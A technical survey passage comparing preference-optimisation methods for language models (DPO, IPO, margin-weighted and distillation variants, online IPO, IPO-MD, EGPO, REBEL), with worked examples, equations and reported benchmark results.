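On a close pair, the weight mostly reduces the influence of labels that disagree with the reward model. For example, with $c=4$ and a reward gap of 1, a label that agrees with the reward model gets a weight of 1.34, while one that disagrees gets 0.07. When labels follow the reward model's probabilities, these weights raise the target for $\beta h$ from $m$ to $cm$.

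Rho states that target for every pair, but the proof covers only close pairs. On a clear pair, contrary labels keep a weight of 1, and the target is $m+\log w(m)$. Because $w$ is at least 1/2 on these pairs, the method lowers the target by at most 0.69, however large the gap, so it dampens easy pairs only weakly.

In Rho's ablation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on about 98,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. Amplifying close pairs alone beat the starting model by a net 80 to 83 points (wins minus losses), compared with 48 to 52 for dampening alone and 42 to 45 for plain DPO. The full method, which does both, beat DPO by 31 to 35 points and IPO by 65 to 68, but beat β-DPO, which adjusts $\beta$ for each batch, by only 2 to 11.

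IPO used the same learning rate as the other methods, which may have put it at a disadvantage, since Viano and colleagues had to lower IPO's learning rate tenfold. Baseline results in this area vary a great deal between papers. In Khorasani and colleagues' experiments on the 8B model, β-DPO's answers won only 8.7% of comparisons with DPO's and were more than twice as long.

### A clear pair and a close pair

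This example uses a clear pair of answers with a reward gap of 2 and a close pair with a gap of 0.2, and assumes that the ratings match these gaps exactly. $\beta$, $\beta_1$ and IPO's $\tau$ are all 0.1. For margin-adaptive DPO, $c$ is 0.6 on the clear pair and 1.57 on the close one. "Many labels" means that annotators choose the better answer as often as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, which is 88% of the time for the clear pair and 55% for the close one.

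| Best margin $h$ | Clear, one label | Close, one label | Clear, many labels | Close, many labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | infinite | infinite | 20 | 2 |
| IPO | 5 | 5 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| RDPO | infinite | infinite | 40 | 4 |
| RIPO | 25 | 7 | 23.8 | 2.5 |
| Margin-adaptive DPO | infinite | infinite | 18.6 | 3.1 |

With one label per pair, only IPO and RIPO stop at a finite margin, and only RIPO gives the clear and close pairs different margins. Margin-adaptive DPO weights the clear pair by 0.87 and the close pair by 1.05, but multiplying a loss by a constant doesn't move its minimum, so the method's advantage depends on the network averaging over similar pairs. Like IPO, RIPO prevents infinite margins, but its limit is considerably looser on clear pairs.

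### What ratings cost, and when a label is safer

UltraFeedback's ratings required no extra annotation because GPT-4 had already produced them, but human ratings take more work. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five annotators judge each pair of responses on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better". The annotators agreed only moderately on which response was better and by how much, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement rose to 0.88 after the researchers kept the three most similar judgements per pair and removed pairs with wide disagreement or no clear winner. The final dataset had 7,118 pairs.

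Scoring answers separately and subtracting the scores also loses information. When two answers had the same helpfulness score out of 5, annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. A win-or-lose label would record that preference, which is lost when the rating gap is zero. Small gaps are also less reliable. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports that the average rating gap was largest on pairs where annotators' ratings and rankings agreed.

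Stronger preferences are somewhat more reliable. Khorasani and colleagues compared one annotator's choice with those of the others on pairs where the others all agreed. It matched 96.4% of the time when the others' preferences were weak and 100% when they were strong. This supports giving strong preferences more weight, but it doesn't establish that "much better" is three times as large a gap as "slightly better", an assumption built into a numerical offset. When Wang and colleagues trained reward models from scratch, subtracting the strength inside the logistic loss left benchmark accuracy at 91.5%, while multiplying the loss by the strength raised it to 92.7%.

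A binary label is safer when raters disagree about how strong a preference is, when their scores are consistently biased, or when there's no trusted evaluation for tuning $\beta_1$ or $V$. Binary labels also contain errors, so *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses the policy's own margin during training to treat each label as correct, reversed or a tie. It reports an average win rate of 60.5% against DPO without using any ratings.

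## Preference labels and targets from another chat model

"Distillation" has two meanings in this literature. In reward model distillation, the policy is trained to match the gaps between a reward model's scores. In the second kind, a chat model (the student) learns from another chat model (the teacher), which may supply answers, judgements of which answer is better, or a probability for every possible next token. Training on UltraFeedback is distillation of the second kind whichever loss is used, because GPT-4 produced the dataset's labels.

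### UltraFeedback and its judge

In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) took 63,967 prompts from six existing datasets. For each prompt, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from Alpaca 7B to GPT-4, and collected an answer from each. GPT-4 then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written reason for each score. It scored all four answers together, which helped keep the scores consistent.

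As a check, three students judged 400 pairs of responses from UltraFeedback and three test sets as a win, tie or loss. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time on average, while two students agreed with each other 55% to 58% of the time. Random guessing would give 33%. By this measure, a label from GPT-4 is about as reliable as a label from one person.

### Zephyr and "distilled DPO"

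Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, used these scores to turn Mistral 7B into a chat model without any human annotation. They trained it in three stages:

1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** The team started with UltraChat, 1.47 million dialogues written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. A model trained on all of them made capitalisation errors and opened answers to simple questions with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences". The team filtered the data down to about 200,000 dialogues.
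2. **Building pairs.** For each UltraFeedback prompt, the answer with the highest average score became the chosen one, and one of the other three, picked at random, became the rejected one. Always rejecting the lowest-scored answer would have given clearer contrasts, but the team wanted more varied and more difficult pairs.
3. **Preference training.** The team ran DPO on the pairs with $\beta=0.1$ for three passes through the data.

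The last stage, distilled DPO (dDPO), uses the ordinary DPO loss and differs from standard DPO only in where the labels come from. The second stage discards the size of the gaps between GPT-4's scores.

Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, ahead of Llama 2 Chat 70B (6.86), a model ten times its size that Meta had trained with RLHF. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 7.94 and GPT-4 8.99, and both were much stronger than Zephyr in mathematics and coding. On the original AlpacaEval, which has no length correction, Zephyr beat an older OpenAI model 90.6% of the time, compared with 92.7% for Llama 2 Chat 70B.

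The team also tested which stages mattered, using a single pass of DPO:

| Training of Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT on UltraChat, then SFT on the chosen answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT on UltraChat, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |

Without SFT, the model did not properly learn the chat format and kept printing the markers that separate turns. Imitating the chosen answers lowered both scores, although Tunstall and colleagues say it made no difference. DPO raised the MT-Bench score using the same chosen answers, so the useful information came from contrasting them with the rejected answers. DPO's gain on AlpacaEval was well within the error margin of about one point.

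Zephyr ranked every training pair correctly after one pass of DPO, but the best model came from three passes. Perfect ranking shows that every margin is positive, but the margins need not be extreme, as they would be in the overfitting that IPO should prevent. Zephyr's learning rate was also very low. Longer DPO training hurt performance when SFT had run for more than one pass.

Zephyr is now mainly of historical interest as a chat model, but researchers have often used its recipe to compare DPO, IPO and other losses. Later projects scaled the recipe up. Tülu 3, for example, released in 2024, used 271,000 prompts, answers from models as large as 72 billion parameters, and GPT-4o as the judge.

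### Pairs without a judge

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) estimated that Tülu 3's GPT-4o labels cost about $10,000 and asked whether they were necessary. They kept the same 8-billion-parameter starting model and the same prompts, but had Qwen 2.5 3B write every chosen answer and Qwen 2.5 1.5B every rejected one, without checking which answer was better. The resulting model matched Tülu 3 on a suite of 11 benchmarks, even though neither Qwen model was stronger than the model learning from them. The Olmo 3 team later adopted this method, called delta learning.

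In a smaller experiment, Geng and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 3B pairs in which the chosen answer had three bold headings and the rejected one had two. The model normally wrote 5.9 headings per answer. Training it to imitate the three-heading answers reduced this to 4.4. Training it with DPO on the pairs instead raised it to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. The pairs pushed the model towards more headings, and DPO has no finite target to stop it from going too far. IPO's target might have limited the effect, but the experiment didn't test this.

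### Matching a teacher's token probabilities

A preference label contains at most one bit of information. If developers can run the teacher themselves and it shares the student's vocabulary, they can also use its probabilities for every next token.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, start from the RLHF objective but measure the KL penalty from the teacher $p$ instead of from a frozen copy of the student $q$. The derivation then follows DPO's. Direct preference knowledge distillation (DPKD) treats the teacher's answer $y_t$ as chosen and the student's answer $y_s$ as rejected:

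$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPKD}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_t|}\log\frac{q(y_t\mid x)}{p(y_t\mid x)}-\frac{\beta}{|y_s|}\log\frac{q(y_s\mid x)}{p(y_s\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. A second term keeps training the student on ordinary pretraining text.

Because the student writes new answers during training, this loss behaves differently from DPO on fixed pairs. Ignoring the division by length, the average margin is

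$$\mathbb{E}_{y_t\sim p}\left[\log\frac{q(y_t)}{p(y_t)}\right]-\mathbb{E}_{y_s\sim q}\left[\log\frac{q(y_s)}{p(y_s)}\right]=-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

If the teacher assigns probabilities of 80% and 20% to two possible answers and the student assigns 50% to each, the average margin is −0.42. This average is at most zero, which it reaches when the student matches the teacher. The teacher's and student's sampled answers then come from the same distribution, so the updates to their probabilities cancel on average. With a fixed set of answers, the updates would not cancel, and training would push the student's probabilities past the teacher's.

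Li and colleagues tested DPKD on GPT-2 and OPT students with 120 million to 1.3 billion parameters, scoring answers by their word overlap with reference answers. On one test set, the smallest student scored 24.6 after DPKD, 23.3 after SFT and 22.8 after ordinary distillation of token probabilities. The closest competitor was MiniLLM, which minimises $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$. DPKD beat it in seven of nine comparisons, but four of those wins were by 0.2 points or less, and each result came from a single random seed.

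*Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models* (Gao, Wan and colleagues, 2025) focuses on student models that gain little from DPO. In its tests, DPO raised the MT-Bench score of Mistral 7B by 0.34 and that of a 1.8-billion-parameter model by only 0.07, and it lowered the score of a 500-million-parameter model by 0.02. The method therefore applies DPO to a larger teacher first and then transfers the result to the student.

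Their simpler method, dual-constrained knowledge distillation (DCKD), makes the student match the DPO-trained teacher $T_{\text{dpo}}$ at every position in both answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DCKD}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}+\alpha\sum_{y\in\{y_w,y_l\}}\sum_t\mathrm{KL}\big(T_{\text{dpo}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

Matching the teacher along a rejected answer doesn't mean imitating that answer, since the teacher may give its tokens low probabilities.

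Advantage-guided distillation (ADPA) instead uses the change that DPO made to the teacher. Let $T_{\text{sft}}$ be the teacher before DPO, and $s_t$ the prompt plus the tokens the student has written so far. The loss sums over every possible next token $a$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ADPA}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}-\gamma\sum_t\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)\log\frac{T_{\text{dpo}}(a\mid s_t)}{T_{\text{sft}}(a\mid s_t)}$$

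If DPO raised a token's probability in the teacher from 50% to 80%, its log-ratio is 0.47. If DPO raised another from 1% to 5%, its log-ratio is 1.61. The loss therefore favours the second token more than three times as strongly, even though the teacher would rarely generate it. On its own, this term would put all the student's probability on the token with the largest log-ratio. The SFT term counteracts this, and Gao and colleagues consider only the teacher's 50 most likely tokens. Even so, a reward model's scores for the student's answers fell once $\gamma$ exceeded 3.

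These are results for Llama 3.2 1B, with Llama 3.1 8B as the teacher. ADPA+ is ADPA starting from a DCKD-trained student:

| Method | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate against ADPA |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 3.29 | 25.1% |
| DPO | 3.40 | 33.2% |
| DPKD | 3.29 | 28.9% |
| DCKD | 3.50 | 37.5% |
| ADPA | 3.88 | 50% by definition |
| ADPA+ | 4.02 | 53.8% |
| Teacher | 6.26 | 81.7% |

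Without $T_{\text{sft}}$, the 500-million-parameter ADPA student had a win rate of only 31.6% against the full method, so the change in the teacher's probabilities was more useful than the probabilities alone. The poor result for DPKD is weak evidence about the original method, because Gao and colleagues trained it on the dataset's fixed preference pairs. The original method uses fresh answers from the student, which make the teacher the end point of training. The comparison didn't include IPO.

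### Labels from a weaker model

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, have a tiny model label pairs for a much larger one. They turn OPT-125M or Qwen2.5-0.5B into a small reward model by training it on 30% of the human labels. It then labels the other 70% of the pairs. The larger model trains on those, with each pair's loss multiplied by the annotator's confidence:

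$$C=2\,\sigma(\text{score gap})-1$$

A score gap of 2 gives a weight of 0.76, and a gap of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.10. The IPO version is $C\big(h-\frac{1}{2\tau}\big)^2$. The paper prints it with a minus sign, which would maximise the error. As in margin-adaptive DPO, the weight changes a pair's influence but not its target.

The table gives the share of prompts on which a separate reward model preferred the trained model's answer to the SFT model's, averaged over dialogue, summarisation and UltraFeedback:

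| Student and loss | Human labels | Weak labels | Weak labels, confidence-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 13B, DPO | 58.4% | 57.9% | 60.3% |
| OPT 13B, IPO | 58.3% | 57.9% | 61.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, DPO | 73.7% | 74.8% | 75.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, IPO | 74.6% | 73.7% | 77.2% |

With GPT-4 as the judge, weighted IPO also beat IPO on human labels, by 57.6% to 55.1% on OPT and 83.6% to 81.4% on Qwen.

The scoring models' labels worked better than the human ones, even though they matched human labels only 63% to 69% of the time on dialogue. One likely explanation is that the scoring models filtered out some of the noise in the labels, as reward models can in distillation. But the size of the gain is uncertain. The middle column uses a different annotator, trained with SFT and DPO, which matched human labels only 52% to 57% of the time, so the last two columns differ in more than the weighting. Each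 result also comes from a single run, and the baselines varied between experiments. OPT 1.3B trained on human dialogue labels scored 64.4% in one of the paper's experiments and 71.5% in another, while the confidence-weighted version scored 69.9%.

The weak annotator failed when Afzali and colleagues used it to judge new answers during training. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 55.1% on dialogue with the weak annotator, compared with 85.3% with an existing reward model. Both the annotator and the reward model had about half a billion parameters, so size was probably not the problem. The weak annotator had been trained on a fixed set of answers that were quite different from the student's.

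### Implicit preference optimisation

A model can also label its own answers, as in implicit preference optimisation (*IPO*, 2025), which shares its abbreviation with identity preference optimisation. The model writes four answers to a prompt, then responds to a second prompt about whether each answer is good. Each answer's score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. Training then uses the ordinary DPO loss.

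Using probabilities avoids the ties that arise when a model grades answers out of 5. On a benchmark of preference pairs, Mistral 7B Instruct picked the better answer 78% of the time with the Yes/No method and 17% with grades, where equal grades counted as errors. After training on 4,000 prompts, Mistral's average over five benchmarks rose from 50.8% to 54.4%. (The paper gives the starting average as 53.5%, which doesn't match its other figures.) Training on labels from an 8-billion-parameter reward model gave 53.1%. With 500 questions per benchmark, the gain over the starting model is larger than sampling error, but the lead over training on the reward model's labels isn't.

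### What the student inherits

A single language model judge can agree with people as often as people agree with each other and still be a riskier source of labels, because its consistent preferences don't cancel out over many similar pairs the way different people's mistakes partly do. Cui and colleagues warn that language models can favour answers because of their position, length or style. A finite target like IPO's limits how far each pair moves the student, but it doesn't correct the direction when a label is wrong.

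The heading experiment shows how far DPO can exaggerate a small, consistent difference in style. If a judge usually picks the longer answer, the student may learn to write answers longer than any in the data. The risk remains without a judge, since the larger of two models may also write longer answers.

Evaluation can hide the labelling model's biases when the same model grades the results. GPT-4 labelled Zephyr's training pairs and also graded it on both chat benchmarks. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 tends to favour models distilled from it and long answers that may be wrong. Some of Zephyr's score therefore probably reflects these biases rather than better answers.

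The student can also inherit gaps in what the labels cover. When Afzali and colleagues trained their annotator on 80% harmlessness labels and 20% helpfulness labels, the student's helpfulness score fell by 3.1 points compared with an even mix. The reverse mix lowered harmlessness by 4.4 points. UltraFeedback has no prompts chosen specifically for safety, and Tunstall and colleagues didn't train Zephyr for it. When they asked the model for a scam text message, it wrote one and added a disclaimer.

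OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms also restrict customers from using model outputs to build competing models. UltraFeedback contains GPT-4's scores alongside answers from OpenAI, Google and Meta models, so a company training on it may have to consider several sets of terms. Generating pairs with open-weight models, as Geng and colleagues did, avoids the terms of closed services, but those models have their own licences.

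## Online IPO and IPO-MD

IPO maximises the probability that the policy's answer is preferred to one from $\mu$, the model that generated the answers in the dataset. With a fixed dataset, $\mu$ never changes. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduces online IPO, in which the policy generates both answers during training, so $\mu$ is always the current policy.

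### Why the opponent matters

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) shows how a population can produce such a cycle even if no individual has one. A third of people always prefer A to B, a third always prefer B to C, and a third always prefer C to A. Each group is indifferent about the other two comparisons.

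Now suppose the model that generated the dataset answered B 80% of the time and A and C 10% each. Against this model's answers, A wins 62% of comparisons, B 50% and C 38%. With $\tau=0.1$ and a uniform reference, IPO's optimal policy answers A 71% of the time, B 22% and C 7%. This policy beats the model that generated the dataset, but it loses 58% of the time to a policy that always answers C.

Collecting a second dataset from the trained policy and retraining from the same reference shifts the most probable answer along the cycle to C, which has a probability of 58%. If $\tau$ is below about 0.096, repeating this procedure never converges.

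If there are only two possible answers, A and B, and A beats B with probability $q$, the gap between their average win probabilities is $q-\frac12$ whatever mix of A and B the opponent produces. Online and offline IPO therefore have the same optimum in this case.

### One training step

Online IPO needs a preference model, which reads a prompt and two answers and estimates the probability $p$ that people would prefer the first. Unlike a reward model, it doesn't give each answer a score of its own, so it can represent cycles. One training step works like this:

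1. The policy writes two answers, $y$ and $y'$, to each prompt in a small batch.
2. The preference model estimates $p$ for each pair.
3. The training program computes the IPO loss for both possible labels and weights them by $p$ and $1-p$.
4. It updates the policy's weights, and the next step starts with new answers.

With $h$ as the margin of $y$ over $y'$, the loss on one pair is

$$p\left(h-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2+(1-p)\left(h+\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

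When a share $p$ of the labels favours $y$, this loss has the same minimum as offline IPO, at $h=(2p-1)/(2\tau)$. The gradient holds the two answers fixed, so it omits the update's effect on which answers the policy generates next.

If probability moves to answers outside the original dataset, online sampling brings those answers into training once they become common, so the loss then covers them. But the preference model was trained on a fixed set of human comparisons and isn't updated during training, so online IPO trains the chat model on the preference model's mistakes.

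### The equilibrium of a preference game

Munos and colleagues treat preference training as a game between two policies. Each tries to write the preferred answer and pays a penalty for straying from the reference. The first player's payoff is

$$p(\pi_1\succ\pi_2)-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_2\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

and the second player's is the same with the roles swapped. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing policy alone. In the three-answer cycle with a uniform reference, both players choose each answer a third of the time. Every possible opponent then wins exactly half of its comparisons, whereas a player who always chose A would lose to C two times out of three.

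The link with online IPO takes only a few steps. Freeze the policy for a moment and call it $\mu$. The loss is now ordinary IPO against $\mu$, and its gradient is zero only at the optimal policy against that opponent. But $\mu$ is the policy itself, so training can stop only at a policy satisfying

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{p(y\succ\pi)/\tau}$$

Such a policy is the best response to itself, so it is the equilibrium of the game. Calandriello and colleagues call it the minimiser of the online loss, but it is more precisely the point where the average update is zero, because the loss has no fixed data distribution to minimise over.

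Even away from the equilibrium, the average online IPO update provably points in the same direction as the self-play update, in which a policy does gradient ascent on its payoff against a copy of itself. When the current policy generates both answers, the $-h$ term of the IPO loss $-h+\tau h^2$ raises the win probability, and the $\tau h^2$ term acts as a true KL penalty.

Online DPO has a different target from online IPO. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the RLHF optimum is a stationary point of online DPO, as it is of offline DPO. With two possible answers, the two targets agree only when people have no preference between the answers.

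Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium represents a divided population better than a reward model does. If the people who prefer A to B become slightly rarer, at 30.3%, with the other two groups at 34.8% each, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks B first, and maximising its reward without a penalty means always answering B. If that group instead becomes slightly more common, the policy always answers A. The equilibrium of the game without a penalty barely moves, giving A and B about 35% each and C 30%. However, the comparison leaves out RLHF's KL penalty. With $\beta=0.1$ and a uniform reference, RLHF would give B 44%, C 32% and A 24%, which is still less balanced than the equilibrium but far from always answering B.

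### IPO-MD and its relation to Nash-MD

IPO-MD changes where the answers come from. ("MD" stands for mirror descent, an optimisation method.) The policy no longer writes them alone. They come from a geometric mixture of the policy and the reference:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y)\propto\pi(y)^{1-\lambda}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\lambda}$$

If the policy gives two answers 80% and 20%, the reference gives them 50% each, and $\lambda=0.125$, the mixture gives them 77% and 23%. Setting $\lambda=0$ recovers online IPO, and $\lambda=1$ trains against the reference as a fixed opponent. (The paper writes $\beta$ for $\lambda$, but it is unrelated to DPO's $\beta$.)

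Sampling whole answers from this mixture is infeasible, so the program mixes the two models' token probabilities at each position. The resulting distribution is somewhat different, and generating text requires running both models.

IPO-MD settles where the policy is the best response to the mixture. Raising that condition to the power $1-\lambda$ and multiplying by $\pi_{\text{ref}}^\lambda$ gives

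$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{(1-\lambda)\,p(y\succ\pi_{\text{mix}})/\tau}$$

So the mixture is itself an equilibrium, for a game with regularisation $\tau/(1-\lambda)$. At $\tau=1$ and $\lambda=0.125$, that is 1.14.

The mixture comes from Nash-MD, which Munos and colleagues designed to find the equilibrium. In its practical version, Nash-MD-PG, the policy generates one answer and the mixture generates the opponent's. The update changes only the first answer's probability, using the preference model's output as a reward. IPO-MD samples both answers from the mixture and updates both probabilities. The two methods have the same fixed point for the same $\tau$ and $\lambda$, but follow different paths to it unless $\lambda=0$. Using both answers can reduce gradient noise, although Calandriello and colleagues prove this only under a condition on the policy and the preference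 model.

### Online methods compared on summaries

Calandriello and colleagues tested the methods on news summarisation. The policy was a T5 model with 770 million parameters, already fine-tuned to write summaries. A 3-billion-parameter preference model, trained on 92,820 human comparisons of Reddit summaries, judged its answers during training. The baselines were online versions of DPO and SLiC, Nash-MD-PG, and a regularised policy gradient method with a reward model, labelled RL. PaLM 2 then compared the summaries on 2,000 prompts for each pairing of three random seeds. The table gives win rates, with the standard deviation across the nine pairings in brackets:

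| Opponent | Online IPO | IPO-MD |
|---|---|---|
| IPO-MD | 51.5% (2.4) | – |
| Online DPO | 60.8% (3.8) | 60.0% (2.8) |
| Online SLiC | 60.8% (2.5) | 59.4% (2.0) |
| Nash-MD-PG | 62.1% (3.0) | 60.8% (2.6) |
| RL | 79.1% (1.2) | 77.8% (0.4) |

Online IPO and IPO-MD were indistinguishable, and both beat every other method. Their lead over RL is probably inflated. The team chose the RL model by its performance against the SFT model after 10,000 steps. For every other method, they chose the settings and checkpoint, from up to 30,000 steps, that did best against that RL model. SLiC did best at the largest $\tau$ tested, so a wider search might have improved its results.

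The best $\tau$ for online IPO was 1, which would keep the policy very close to the SFT model if the loss summed log-ratios over a whole summary. Win probabilities differ by at most 1, so the optimal policy could multiply the odds between two summaries by at most $e$, about 2.7, relative to the SFT model. Such a policy could hardly win 79% of comparisons with the RL model, so the loss probably averaged log-ratios over tokens.

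Online IPO and DPO also clearly outperformed their offline versions across values of $\tau$. Calandriello and colleagues caution that the set-up strongly favours online training, because the starting model could already write good summaries. The online methods also trained on prompts from the news dataset used for evaluation, while the human comparisons were about Reddit posts. They describe the results as limited to one task and one small model, and leave a full chat model to future work.

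### Getting to the equilibrium

*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) adapts online IPO to guarantee that training reaches the fixed point. EGPO first takes a trial step against the current policy. It then returns to the starting point and takes the real step against the policy the trial step produced. Using this anticipated opponent stops the policy from circling the equilibrium.

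When every answer has its own parameter, the distance to the equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor at each step. But the proof only holds for learning rates up to roughly one over twice the number of possible answers. With 1,000 answers and a regularisation strength of 0.1, the distance is guaranteed to shrink by only about 0.005% per step, and a language model has far more possible answers than that.

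Experiments with Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, are more encouraging. On safety prompts, EGPO beat the reference 77% of the time, compared with 66% to 73% for two simpler forms of online IPO. In direct comparisons, it beat one of them 56–58% of the time and the other 65–66%. The same preference model guided training and judged the answers, so the test measures how well each method optimised for that model rather than whether people would like the answers.

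Zhou and colleagues also report non-transitive preferences, citing a baseline that did worse than Nash-MD against the reference but narrowly beat Nash-MD directly. Both methods beat the reference, so this result is not a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It also doesn't show that such cycles are common in real preferences.

### REBEL: regressing reward gaps on fresh samples

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, go back to a reward model but keep the fresh answers. In each round $t$, the current policy $\pi_t$ writes two answers, the reward model scores them, and training minimises

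$$\left(\frac1\eta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)}-\log\frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_t(y')}\right]-\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)\right)^2$$

This is the reward distillation loss with $\beta=1/\eta$, except that the policy from the previous round replaces the fixed reference model. An exact solution multiplies each answer's probability under that policy by $e^{\eta r}$ and rescales. Ten exact rounds with $\eta=1$ therefore give the same policy as a single RLHF problem with $\beta=0.1$. Unless the reward includes its own penalty, each round lets the policy drift further from its starting point.

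REBEL's theoretical guarantee holds even if the loss isn't zero on every possible pair. If the average squared error on the sampled pairs is at most $\epsilon$, the best policy from $T$ rounds falls short of any comparison policy by an amount of order $\sqrt{1/T}+\sqrt{C\epsilon}$. Here $C$ is the largest factor by which the comparison policy makes an answer more probable than the sampling distribution does. The guarantee is therefore weak for good answers that the model almost never writes.

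On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 compared the outputs of Pythia models with human summaries:

| Method | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 24.9% | 28.2% |
| Offline DPO | 42.7% | 53.7% |
| Iterative DPO | 47.2% | 63.1% |
| PPO | 51.7% | 67.4% |
| REBEL | 55.1% | 70.2% |

Iterative DPO used the same code as REBEL but replaced the reward gap with a win-or-lose label. REBEL's lead of seven to eight points therefore suggests that the size of the gap was useful information. In NVIDIA's offline experiment, however, squared-error distillation did worse than DPO, which is evidence against this. REBEL also took less time and memory than PPO, which has to train a second network to predict rewards.

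A test with Llama-3-8B-Instruct separates fresh samples from repeated rounds. The model wrote five answers per prompt, and REBEL trained on the best and worst. DPO trained on the same first batch:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.9% | 22.3% |
| DPO | 44.9% | 34.0% |
| REBEL, round 1 | 48.3% | 34.5% |
| REBEL, round 2 | 50.0% | 30.4% |
| REBEL, round 3 | 49.7% | 30.0% |

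With either loss, most of the improvement came from one batch of the model's own answers. Later rounds added little on AlpacaEval 2 and lowered the Arena-Hard score. Gao and colleagues suspect that the drop reflects overfitting to the training prompts.

### How much fresh samples help

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varied how often the model that generates the answers receives the policy's latest weights. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on 1,000 user prompts, and a reward model picked the best and worst answers. Even the offline run used answers from the starting model, so the comparison isolates the effect of refreshing the answers. They also included group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's reward with the average for its prompt.

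| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3% | 27.8% |
| DPO, never refreshed | 53.2% | 38.2% |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 81.6% | 43.0% |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 updates | 78.7% | 49.8% |
| DPO, refreshed every update | 83.1% | 50.4% |
| GRPO | 75.2% | 54.3% |

Refreshing the answers greatly improved scores on both benchmarks. Lanchantin and colleagues conclude that occasional refreshing works about as well as refreshing at every update. The AlpacaEval 2 scores support this, but on Arena-Hard the run with ten updates between refreshes was seven points behind, well outside the confidence intervals.

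There is also theoretical support for using fresh samples. Kim and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of comparisons that any offline method needs if its answers come only from the starting policy. On-policy training can avoid most of the extra comparisons, and the reduction can be exponential.

A weak starting model can reverse the result. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?*, compared one round of DPO on UltraFeedback's existing answers with one round on the model's own answers. The same preference model labelled both sets. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

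| Starting model | Before | Existing answers | Own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr 7B after SFT | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

After a first round of training on existing answers, Zephyr reached 33.3% with a second round on its own answers, compared with 23.8% with a second round on the existing ones. Sun and colleagues infer that models first need varied answers to learn what people prefer, and later need high-quality ones. UltraFeedback includes answers from much stronger models, which a weak model can't produce for itself. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) similarly describes online preference optimisation in general as reshaping what a model already does more than broadening it. Phi-2's scores are too low and too close together to provide much further evidence.

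### What fresh samples cost

Online training needs extra computation mainly to generate text, and then to judge it. Calandriello and colleagues used 16 TPU chips for each online run and 8 for each offline run. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 GPUs for training and another 8 to generate answers. Refreshing the generating model less often lets the machines that run it process many prompts in parallel instead of waiting for each update. But too long a gap can make training unstable, as happened with DPO on the chat prompts when there were 100 updates between refreshes.

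*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) avoids repeated calls to a judge by generating one batch of the model's own answers before training and mixing it with existing pairs. It does not refresh this batch during training, but the REBEL results suggest that the first batch can provide most of the benefit.

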